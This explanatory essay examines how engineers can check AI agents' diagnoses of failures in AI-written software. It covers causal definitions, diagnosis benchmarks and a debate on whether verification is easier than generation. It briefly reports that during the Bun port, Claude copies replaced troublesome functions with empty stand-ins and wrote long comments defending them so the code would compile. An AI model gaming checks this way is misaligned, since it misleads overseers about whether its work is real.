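# Checking an AI's diagnosis of a system that AI built

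## Diagnosing a system that no person designed

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and then correcting it. It starts from a symptom, which is an observed failure such as a crash, a wrong total on an invoice, or a page that never loads. A diagnosis is a claim about what caused the symptom. A useful diagnosis also gives the mechanism, the chain of steps by which the cause produced the symptom. "The server ran out of memory" hardly counts, because it doesn't explain what used the memory up. A colleague can investigate a more specific claim, such as "The upload function never releases its memory when an upload fails, and after thousands of failures the server had none left."

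AI now does much of this diagnosis. An agent is a language model that can also run commands and edit files, so it can read a failed program's logs, search the code and propose a repair with little supervision. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond first when a live system fails and call a person only for something "genuinely novel". Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to adopt this approach and the agents to succeed in many cases.

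Checking a diagnosis is harder when AI also wrote the system that failed. An AI-built system is software, or an AI model, whose design and code came mostly from AI, so that no person has a working picture of it. A working picture lets someone predict, before running anything, how a change in one part will affect the others. Its absence is the most important part of the definition. An engineer may have an agent write every line and still read the result closely enough to know it well, in which case the system doesn't meet the definition. Maintainers of old software face some of the same difficulties when everyone who understood it has left, but now a system can be in that state on the day of its release.

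### Asking the author

For most of the history of software, someone debugging a program could ask the person who wrote it. The author could say whether an odd behaviour was deliberate or a mistake, which is often impossible to tell from the code alone. The author might also remember which parts had never worked properly, and could quickly rule out a bad diagnosis. For example, if a newcomer blamed a checkout bug on the code that retries failed payments, the author would know that this code never runs during checkout.

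Large companies rely heavily on what their experienced engineers know. Their older systems contain years of assumptions and dependencies that nobody wrote down, and often only these engineers understand how the parts fit together, as Stokel-Walker reported in *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026).

Having a system's author available never guaranteed a correct diagnosis. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, alone and in about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives a long sample of the crashes and memory leaks that the team fixed in a single later release, although Sumner was still there to ask about the early code. Authors forget things, leave the company and defend their own work. But they were a second source of knowledge about the system, because what they knew did not come from reading the same files as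 the diagnoser, the person or AI that proposes the diagnosis.

When agents write the code, that second source is mostly gone. An engineer can ask the same model that wrote the program, but unless the team kept a record of the original session, its answer will be based only on the files, as a newcomer's would be.

Tests and documentation used to fill part of the gap, but they do so less well if agents wrote them too. Suppose a shop wants to hold a reserved item for ten minutes, and an agent takes this to mean ten seconds. The agent writes code that releases the item after ten seconds, a test that checks for this, and a manual page that describes it as the rule. Anybody who consults the code, test and manual will find them consistent, with no hint that the shop wanted ten minutes.

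Some evidence suggests that engineers already work under these conditions, though it comes from an interested party. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey that Undo, which sells AI-powered root-cause analysis, commissioned from the research firm Coleman Parkes. The firm surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineering team fully understands it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, adds that an engineer who must maintain a large piece of software that an agent produced in seconds may never acquire the detailed knowledge that earlier generations got from writing the code themselves.

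In the same survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination, a confident but unsupported statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's root cause. This suggests that wrong diagnoses are a common experience, but not how often they occur. Leaders at a company with one wrong diagnosis in a thousand and at a company with one in three would both be counted in the 93%, so an engineer can't use the figure to decide how far to trust the next diagnosis.

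### How much software agents now write

The best-documented case of an organisation where AI writes most of the code is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Montoro reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Claude's share of the code that went into the company's products rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

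Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, so the exact percentage means less than it seems to. Anthropic also reports there that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Engineers can't read 45 times faster than they did in 2024, so the share of the code that any one person knows well seems very likely to have dropped.

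The definition of an AI-built system also includes AI models. Anthropic does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new generations of its leading models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes this statement from the amended prospectus of November.

Elsewhere, agents have rewritten whole programs. GitHub used them to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in the programming language Rust, producing 800,000 lines. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of that size "wasn't affordable before agents". InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and went through 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted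 for approval), with human review and automated tests. That averages more than 6,000 lines of finished code per pull request, which is a lot for a reviewer to take in.

The rewrite of Bun went faster still, and Sumner's detailed account shows what review looks like at this scale. In May 2026 Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from a language called Zig into Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once and a peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner, who directed the port using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. The new version has run inside Claude Code since a release on 17 June, and the port cost an estimated $165,000, as Willison noted in *8th July 2026* (2026).

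No person could read all of this code before it went in, and Sumner openly asks how anybody is supposed to review an addition of a million lines. Part of the answer was to have other copies of Claude review the code, at least two for every copy that wrote it. The reviewers received the change without any of the writer's reasoning, and Sumner instructed them to find ways it was wrong. They caught faults such as one where the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it a moment later, then freed the block itself, so the library would have freed it again. The faulty code had compiled and looked plausible.

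Bun is a favourable case, however. The port copied an existing design file by file, and people on the team knew that design. The team's test suite predated the port, had about a million checks and did not depend on the program's language. Any difference in behaviour between the Rust and Zig versions was also a clue. A system that agents wrote from scratch has no older version to compare it with, and if agents also wrote its tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstandings as the code.

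### The order service

In an invented example, an online shop runs an order service, a program that takes a customer's order, looks up stock and prices, and passes the order on for payment. AI agents wrote the service, its tests and its documentation. The engineers who own it approve releases, but none of them could draw a diagram of how it works from memory.

One release of a service contains 200 changes. Since that release, 5% of test runs have timed out because the service took too long to answer, and the other 95% have passed. An engineer asks a diagnosing agent why the timeouts happen.

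The agent reads the code and the logs and blames change 137, which altered the cache-eviction function. A cache is a small, fast store of recently used data that saves the service from slow reads of the main database. When the cache fills up, the eviction function decides which entries to remove. According to the agent, the function has been removing entries that the service is about to need again ever since change 137, so the service has to fetch them from the database, and occasionally these fetches pile up until an order times out. The agent offers a one-line fix.

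Change 137 may well be the cause, but 199 other changes went out in the same release, and one of those, or two in combination, could be at fault instead. The test machines may also have slowed down that week for unrelated reasons. If a person had written change 137, the engineer would now talk to them. But an agent wrote it, and the only remaining record of its thinking is a short description attached to the change.

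The engineer could read the eviction function and see whether the agent's diagnosis seems reasonable. It probably will, because language models are good at making even wrong explanations sound reasonable. The engineer could also ask a second agent to check the first, but if the second agrees, it is unclear how much more the engineer knows.

### The regress

The second agent is a checker. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a diagnosis, and it may be a person, a model, a test or some other program. The engineer's position, put generally, is this:

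1. Trust in a diagnosis requires a check.
2. A check is worth only as much as its checker.
3. The checker is another system, and its reliability needs a check in turn.
4. Steps 2 and 3 apply to that further check as well, and to every check after it.

If all of this holds, the engineer will either keep adding checkers forever or stop at one that nobody has checked. The verification regress is the threat that every checker needs another checker.

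Some made-up numbers show how much the second step matters. Suppose the diagnosing agent is right 60% of the time, and the second agent accepts 90% of correct diagnoses. If the second agent also accepts 80% of wrong ones, then out of every 100 diagnoses it will accept 54 correct ones and 32 wrong ones. An accepted diagnosis is then right about 63% of the time, barely more often than an unchecked one. If the second agent accepts only 10% of wrong diagnoses, it will accept the same 54 correct ones but only 4 wrong ones, and an accepted diagnosis is right about 93% of the time. In both cases, the engineer sees only that the second agent agrees. To tell them apart, the engineer has to find out how often the second agent accepts wrong diagnoses, which is the further check required in the third step.

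Something like the third step happened during the Bun port. When Sumner wanted every part of the new program to compile, the copies of Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and adding long comments to justify the workarounds. Two reviewers already checked each change, but Sumner was watching the reviewers and had to correct them. The practice stopped after he told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of defence.

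When people did the checking, the chain of checks ended with a person, usually the author or a senior engineer whose record the others knew. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and companies shipped software for decades without anybody checking the reviewers, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But Hochstein points out that people know how to reason about the behaviour of those they work with, and that agents behave in ways humans would not have expected. Hochstein also worries that agents may make a complex failure worse while trying to repair it, because the people who then step in have to make sense of the software and the agents together. A checking agent that can only accept or reject a diagnosis is less dangerous, but it still adds another complicated system for people to understand.

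The shop wants a working order service and doesn't need certainty, so modest confidence would be enough to ship a one-line fix. But even modest confidence requires some reason to believe that the checker rarely accepts a wrong diagnosis.

Two questions follow. The first is whether checking a diagnosis is easier than finding it. An engineer who could never have picked change 137 out of 200 might still be able to confirm that it is the cause, perhaps with a far simpler tool than the agent that found it. Or confirming it might require the same working understanding of the service that nobody has. The second is whether the chain of checkers can end on grounds that deserve trust, or whether it just ends when the team runs out of time. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about how beliefs in general are justified.

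## What a root-cause claim asserts

The agent's diagnosis of the order service is that change 137 caused the timeouts by making the cache evict entries that the service still needed. This diagnosis combines several claims, and good evidence for one can leave the others open. To check it, an engineer has to know what would make it false. The eviction function might work correctly, or it might be faulty but unrelated to the timeouts. Undoing the change might even stop the timeouts for a reason that the agent never considered.

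### Six claims about change 137

1. The fault exists. Since change 137, the eviction function has removed entries that the service is about to need.
2. The fault was active in the failing run. In the test runs that timed out, the function really did remove such entries.
3. Without the fault, the failure would not have occurred. The same runs would have finished in time if change 137 had been absent.
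4. The fault acted through the stated mechanism. The removals forced extra database reads, and these piled up until the order ran out of time.
5. Nothing else would have sufficed. No other change in the release, and nothing about the test machines, would have produced these timeouts on its own.
6. Removing the fault is the right remedy. The one-line fix is a better response than, say, a bigger cache.

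An engineer could confirm that the fault exists by reading the function and still not know whether it causes the timeouts. If the cache on a test machine never fills up, the eviction function never runs there. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in two demonstration applications to make diagnosis exercises for AI agents. They rejected 46 of their 800 planned faults because no stable or diagnosable symptom appeared. The applications ran on Kubernetes, which spreads programs across a group of machines and can hide a fault by working around it. If a fault makes one machine refuse new programs, for example, Kubernetes may start them on another.

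The agent can blame the right change and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose change 137 also made the eviction function lock the cache while it runs, and orders time out waiting for the lock. Undoing the whole change would remove the lock and stop the timeouts. The agent's one-line fix would correct only which entries the function removes, so the timeouts would continue.

Listing the abnormal events in order is also not enough. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) presents a tool that compares passing and failing test runs, picks out features that distinguish them, and arranges those features in the order they occur. Each feature is a real difference between the runs, but the tool does not verify that one feature causes the next, so its chain is evidence for a repair agent to act on but not proof.

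If a single run would have passed without change 137, then nothing else would have sufficed to make it fail. Saying that nothing else would have sufficed adds information when a diagnosis covers many runs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test runs timed out, 30 because of change 137 and 20 because of a slow network. If the agent blamed change 137 for all 50, it would be right about 30, and 2% of runs would still time out after a perfect fix for that change.

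Whether the fix is right depends partly on what the shop wants. If the agent wrote change 137 to stop the service from running out of memory, undoing it would replace timeouts with crashes. Different edits can often repair the same failure, so a fix that works may still be in the wrong place.

### The but-for test

The third claim on the list is what lawyers call "but-for" causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the standard test, which counts one event as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. For the order service, this means comparing a run that timed out with the same run without change 137. The test works in what Halpern considers arguably the most common kind of case, but it can fail when two possible causes are present.

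The but-for test can fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, either might be enough to burn the forest down. Removing only one of them would then not prevent the fire, so by the but-for test neither caused it. The same would happen in the order service if orders timed out after 10 seconds and changes 137 and 52 each added a 12-second delay. An engineer who undid only change 137 would see the same timeouts as before and wrongly conclude that it wasn't a cause.

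Another difficulty arises when one cause acts before a second that would have had the same effect. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

When a failure needs two causes together, the but-for test correctly identifies both, though the engineer may have hoped for one. Suppose change 137 doubles the number of database reads, change 52 doubles the time each read takes, and the service can handle either change but not both. Removing either one prevents the timeouts, so an agent that has to name one root cause may just name whichever it tried first.

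Faults do combine in practice. *VERSE* (2026) took recorded runs in which AI agents had solved their tasks, planted faults in them, and replayed them. Across three pairs of faults and 780 paired tests, the two faults together changed the outcome of more runs than either did alone. That doesn't prove that any run needed both faults to fail, since two unrelated faults would also spoil more runs than one.

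### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause in 2001 that handles these cases better, and Halpern's 2015 paper simplifies it. The definition starts from a model of the system, which consists of variables and equations that give the value of each variable from the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and ignores its equation. In the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

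- X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- There is some other value x′, and some set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome does not happen when X is set to x′ and everything in W stays at the value it actually had.
- X is minimal. X may stand for several variables together, but no smaller selection of them meets the other two conditions.

If W is empty, the middle condition is the but-for test. It extends that test by letting us hold parts of what actually happened fixed while we change the suspected cause.

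A version of the bottle story for the order service shows how this works. Suppose change 88 broke the connection to the payment service, which an order contacts only after it has looked up the stock. In the failing run, change 137 made the stock lookup time out, so the order never reached payment. Without change 137, it would have reached payment and timed out there. Let each variable be 1 if the thing it describes is present or happens, and 0 if not. The equations are:

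- Stock timeout = change 137
- Payment timeout = 1 if change 88 = 1 and stock timeout = 0; otherwise 0
- Order timeout = 1 if stock timeout = 1 or payment timeout = 1; otherwise 0

| Case | Change 137 | Change 88 | Stock timeout | Payment timeout | Order timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove change 137 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove change 137, freeze payment timeout at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (frozen) | 0 |
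| Remove change 88 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Change 137 fails the but-for test because the order still times out without it. But payment did not time out in the actual run, so the definition allows the payment-timeout variable to be held at 0. Removing change 137 then prevents the order timeout, so change 137 is an actual cause. Change 88 is not an actual cause, because the stock lookup did time out, and removing change 88 does not prevent the order timeout, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

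Under the modified definition, when either of two faults would have been enough to produce the failure, neither is an actual cause alone. The two together are the cause, and each is part of it. When the failure needed both faults, each is a cause by itself. The distinction is useful to an engineer, who must undo both changes in the first case but can undo either one in the second.

An actual cause may still be the wrong thing to fix. Change 137 caused the timeout in the table, but an engineer who removed it would get timeouts at the payment step instead. Change 137 therefore isn't a root cause in the usual sense of a fault whose removal would have prevented the failure.

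The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. If the engineer leaves out the stock and payment timeouts, the model includes only the fact that either change leads to an order timeout, and nothing in it distinguishes change 137 from change 88. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026), which applies actual causality to failed software tests, uses simple models like this, in which inputs directly determine the outcome. They require less knowledge of the system, but they leave out the intermediate steps that decided the case above. Nobody has a working understanding of the order service, so someone would have to infer those steps from the code and logs or trust the agent's account of them.

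### Whether complex failures have a root cause

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, called it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. Cook argued that a visible failure needs several faults at once, each necessary and none sufficient without the others. He thought people single out one cause because of a social and cultural need to blame, rather than a technical understanding of failure.

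The order service could easily fit this description. Perhaps the timeouts occur only because the eviction function removes entries too soon, the test machines have small caches, the database is busy and the time limit is ten seconds. Nothing in the failing runs shows that the eviction function is the root cause and the other three are background conditions.

However, if each contributor is necessary, then removing any one of them would have prevented the failure. The claim "Without change 137, these runs would have passed" is then true, however many other contributors there were, while the same claim about a change that only corrected a spelling mistake in the manual would be false. Similarly, in Halpern's forest fire example, when the fire needs both the match and the lightning, each is a but-for cause. A diagnosis can therefore identify one useful intervention, and be right or wrong about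 it, without naming every contributor.

Cook's objection does count against a diagnosis that presents change 137 as the whole explanation. It also suggests that the diagnosis alone doesn't determine the remedy. The engineer may choose to change the eviction function because that is easy, while a colleague could reasonably prefer a bigger cache.

### Three causes behind one complaint

Anthropic faced a hard case of this kind in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

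| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

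Only the first two changes were in effect at the same time, and each change affected different users. Anthropic says the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Someone who had trouble in late March and again on 18 April might have made the same complaint twice about problems with different causes.

Even the claim that a fault existed was partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic lowered the reasoning default to spare users very long waits, and the change worked as intended. Anthropic decided that this was the wrong tradeoff only after complaints.

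The deletion bug was clearly a fault, but it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had already passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later asked Claude to review the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

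Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from Claude's standing instructions and measuring the effect of each removal. It reports that the line caused harm in combination with other changes to those instructions, so some of those changes may have been but-for causes as well. Removing the line was a sensible remedy whether or not they were.

The deletion bug also shows that a diagnosis can explain one symptom better than another. Anthropic gives a detailed mechanism for the forgetfulness, in which Claude kept working while losing its record of why it had chosen each step. Some users had also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic says only that it believes the bug caused this, because the deletions stopped Claude Code from reusing stored text.

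Some users doubted that Anthropic had resolved every issue. Fortune (2026) quoted one who had found Claude Code "barely usable" for the past couple of days. A single complaint is weak evidence of a fourth cause, since people sometimes have trouble with software that is working normally. But finding three causes doesn't rule out a fourth, and Anthropic claimed only to have resolved the three it found.

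### Correct answers without a path

An agent can also name the right cause without establishing how it led to the symptom. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this an ungrounded diagnosis and present a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that can detect it. The benchmark has 500 failures in applications made up of many services, which are small programs that call one another over a network.

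To mark an agent's account of how a failure spread, the researchers needed to know how it really spread. They used failures that people had caused by deliberately injecting faults, so they knew the cause in advance and could work forwards from it, verifying each effect in turn until they reached the symptom. Working backwards from the symptom would have relied on the same kind of reasoning that they wanted to test.

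The researchers tested 11 leading models, which on average found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases. The models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. If both figures are shares of all cases, about one in five answers that named a correct service lacked such a path.

The gap between 20.7% and 76.0% comes partly from failures with more than one cause. The data card for *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), which appears to describe the same 500 cases, gives the example of a hotel-booking application with faults in two services, "geo" and "profile". An agent that blamed only "geo" would have named a correct service but missed the exact set.

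Tracing a planted fault forwards to its effects gives unusually reliable labels, but only for planted failures, and they can reveal the answer to an agent that sees them. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) examines a different collection of 451 planted faults, each with a map of how the failure spread. A simple ranking that followed the map's arrows upstream put the right service first in 89.1% of cases, compared with 35.0% for random guessing, because each map had been drawn around the planted fault.

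Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, also injected faults but based their labels on what an expert should be able to observe. Three engineers separately reviewed the evidence for each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Labeling cases this way seems fairer to an agent when a fault has real effects that leave no trace in the data.

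The weakness in tracing paths also appears in individual agents' reasoning. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 diagnostic runs and found that agents had more trouble reconstructing how a fault spread between services than identifying which services it reached, even when they had correctly named its source. Several of these researchers also worked on OpenRCA 2.0, so the two results are not fully independent.

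Wang and colleagues found a similar gap by looking at what agents inspected. For each of the 754 failures in Cloud-OpsBench, they listed the facts an investigator would need to justify the correct answer, allowing for alternative routes. OpenAI's GPT-5, an older model by late 2026, gave the correct answer in 68% of cases on each of the two applications. But it reached close to half of those correct answers without having collected the necessary evidence (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other).

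In one case, the response time of a shop's product catalogue had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the catalogue's code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. It had confirmed that the catalogue was slow but only guessed why, and an overloaded machine or a slow network can look much the same from outside.

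The researchers also checked whether their own lists were too strict. They read 100 incomplete investigations in which GPT-5 or one of two other models had still reached the correct answer. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source, and in 22, the evidence still fitted more than one explanation. Only 5 had established the cause by a valid route that was missing from the lists.

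Better tools for organising an investigation narrowed the gap. On the larger application, the model GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence in 38% of cases when it ran in a simple loop and in 81% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Its accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%. Complete evidence does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In about a fifth of cases, a small model, Qwen3-14B, collected everything it needed and still gave the wrong answer.

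How much a missing path matters depends on what the engineer plans to do. Rolling back change 137 will stop the timeouts if the runs would have passed without that change, whatever the mechanism. Shipping the agent's one-line fix is riskier, because it works only if the agent is also right about how the eviction function causes the delay. The claim behind the rollback is also easier to check, because the engineer can run the tests without change 137 and doesn't need to know how the cache works.

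## Whether checking a root cause is easier than finding it

If judging a diagnosis takes much less skill than producing one, the engineer may not need a second agent to check the claim about change 137. A short script that runs the order service with and without the change might be enough, and it is easier to trust than another language model because people can read and understand it.

### The case for easy checking

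The argument that checking is easier has three premises:

1. A search covers many candidates, and a check covers one. The agent had to consider 200 changes, their combinations, and causes outside the release such as slow test machines. The engineer has to consider only change 137.
2. A search includes checks. The agent can't know that it has found the cause unless it can tell causes from harmless changes, so a search that ends in knowledge costs at least as much as one check.
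3. The agent can pass on its evidence. A witness is a piece of evidence that lets others confirm a claim without repeating the search for it. If the agent finds an order that always times out with change 137 and never without it, the engineer can run that order and ignore how the agent found it.

John D. Cook (2024) gives an extreme example from arithmetic in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and gives you only the product, finding the primes is practically impossible, but you can check a proposed answer in a split second.

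The second premise fails if the agent only guessed, because checking a guess can take far more work than making it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds but which would take years to test for its effects on health. Similarly, "the network was slow that week" is easy to propose but hard to check if nobody kept records of the network. Checking is therefore easy compared with finding and confirming a cause, but not compared with merely naming one.

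Wei also describes tasks that take about as long to check as to solve, and one of them is close to diagnosis. Understanding someone else's data-processing code well enough to verify that it works can take as long as writing it yourself. An engineer who checks the agent's diagnosis by reading the eviction function and everything that depends on it may save very little time.

### What NP implies

People often support the argument with a concept from computer science called NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. One such question is whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, and the witness is a correctly filled grid.

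P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a witness. Every question in P is also in NP, because the computer can ignore the witness and work out the answer. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains questions outside P, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not always quick to find.

The engineer would learn little about change 137 even from a proof. It would show that some questions are hard to answer even though their answers are easy to check, but not that the answer to "What caused these timeouts?" is easy to check. It would also concern the hardest cases as questions grow without limit, while the engineer has one release with 200 changes.

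Problems in NP are also guaranteed to have short witnesses only for "yes" answers. For example, a correctly filled grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short witness that would always prove that a puzzle has none, for puzzles of any size. Questions whose "no" answers have witnesses that can be checked quickly form a class called co-NP. "Does every order finish in time?" resembles these questions, because one slow order proves that the answer is "no", while no single order can prove that it is "yes".

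### The dispute over Wentworth's example

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one. He thinks the opposite intuition comes from people who have spent a lot of time on problems in NP. Those problems are easy to check by definition, so they aren't evidence that checking is usually easy.

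In Wentworth's counterexample, writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is much easier than checking whether a given program halts. A simple program that prints a word and ends will halt, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters thought the comparison unfair, because whoever writes a halting program usually knows why it halts and could explain. A similar example from the discussion was multiplying two large primes, which is easy. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors, but checking is easy if they are also given the primes.

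One reply goes further and argues that checking a yes-or-no answer need never be harder than solving the problem, provided the checker may use any valid method. In the worst case, the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem from scratch. This is little help to the engineer, who asked an agent because nobody on the team could diagnose the timeouts.

The longest exchange is between Wentworth and a commenter who thinks people can delegate a lot of work to AI. The commenter argued that most people's intuition that checking is easier comes from everyday life rather than from NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter also argued that a checker can refuse unclear cases. Someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one whose behaviour is hard to predict.

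Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easier only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one were punishable by death, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Wentworth thinks checking becomes hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, especially when an adversary may be searching for something that will fool the checker. For example, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

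The commenter agreed that it is very hard to verify that arbitrary software is secure, since a defender has to look everywhere an attacker could have hidden a flaw. But once somebody has pointed out a flaw, confirming it is usually easy. An AI could therefore search for flaws and a person could confirm what it finds. The commenter challenged Wentworth to produce a program with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has claimed it exists.

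Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such cases, however common they were, because a correct claim that is too hard to confirm will probably look like a false alarm. Not having seen such a case is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth also pointed to juries, which hear each lawyer explain the flaws in the other's case and still reach unreliable verdicts. Another commenter objected that juries may go wrong for different reasons, such as misunderstanding the court's instructions.

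The first commenter disagreed that the question was so hard to investigate. If some flaws are impossible to confirm, others should take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and people can look for those. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who can't convince anyone that a vulnerability exists can demonstrate it by breaking into the system. The commenter had looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

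Wentworth's answer matters more when nobody finds out whether the diagnosis was right. If the engineer removes change 137 and the timeouts continue, the mistake will be obvious within days. But if the agent blamed the right change and described the wrong mechanism, rolling back the change will still stop the timeouts, and nobody may ever learn of the mistake. Planted faults, like those in OpenRCA 2.0, help because the researchers already know the correct diagnosis.

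Another commenter argued that a team relying on an AI to point out flaws can keep fixing the ones it finds without ever learning that none remain. The same commenter had been unable to write tests to confirm some bug fixes, because a problem can be hard to reproduce even when the programmer knows exactly what it is. This is a modest counterexample of the kind the first commenter had asked for.

In another essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano comes from Christiano's belief that checking is generally easy. If it is, delegation should generally work. A commenter on the essay adds that most real-world problems lie outside NP. One reason is that nobody has defined them precisely enough to say what a correct answer would be. "Find the root cause" is too vague in this way until someone separates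 the claims it contains.

### Easy and hard parts of a diagnosis

The first commenter's point about flaws favours the engineer, because a diagnosis is mostly a claim that a particular flaw exists. But only some of the six claims about change 137 are of this kind.

| Claim about change 137 | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault exists | One sequence of orders after which the function removes an entry that the next order needs | An argument that no sequence can do this |
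| It was active in the failing run | A record of such a removal during the run | A complete record with no such removal |
| Without it, the run would have passed | The same run passes without the change | The same run times out without the change |
| It acted through the stated mechanism | Evidence for every step from removal to timeout | One step that did not happen |
| Nothing else would have sufficed | An argument that covers every other possible cause | One such timeout that another cause produced alone |
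| The one-line fix is the right remedy | A comparison with the alternatives, and assurance that the fix breaks nothing | One clearly better alternative, or one order that the fix breaks |

It takes little work to confirm that the fault exists but a lot to rule it out. The engineer doesn't have to rule it out, and can instead withhold belief until the agent produces a sequence of orders that shows the fault. Under this policy, the engineer will turn away some correct diagnoses that the agent can't demonstrate, but won't accept a nonexistent fault as long as the demonstration shows what the agent says it does.

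The mechanism is a series of smaller claims, one for each step from the removal to the timeout. With a good record of the run, an engineer could confirm each step separately, and the work would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. Without a record, the engineer may have to reproduce the failure to observe it.

The claim that nothing else would have sufficed is much harder to check. Suppose the engineer removes change 137 and runs the tests 1,000 times. A single timeout from the same bottleneck would show that something else can produce the symptom. If all 1,000 runs pass, the timeouts have clearly become rarer, but a timeout rate of 0.3% would still produce 1,000 passes in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 orders a day would have about 30 timeouts a day.

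The choice of remedy has the same weakness whenever it includes a claim that the fix will do no harm. That claim is false if the fix breaks even one order, and a list of successful orders can't completely rule that out.

### Counting the tests

The 200 changes allow a rough comparison of the work needed to find a root cause and to check one, assuming that exactly one change is at fault and that a test reliably distinguishes good versions of the service from bad ones. Only 5% of runs time out, so each test would have to consist of many runs.

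The engineer can then find the bad change by bisection, which halves the list of suspects with each test. The first test uses a version with only the first 100 changes. If it fails, the bad change is among those 100; otherwise it is among the rest. The number of suspects falls from 200 to 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, which takes 8 tests. Checking the agent's claim takes 2 tests, one with change 137 and one without it.

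Checking the cause takes a quarter as many tests as finding it, which is useful but far smaller than the difference between multiplying and factoring. The agent also contributes little in a case this clear-cut. An engineer with a reliable test could find change 137 without the agent, because a script can run all 8 tests with no information about caches.

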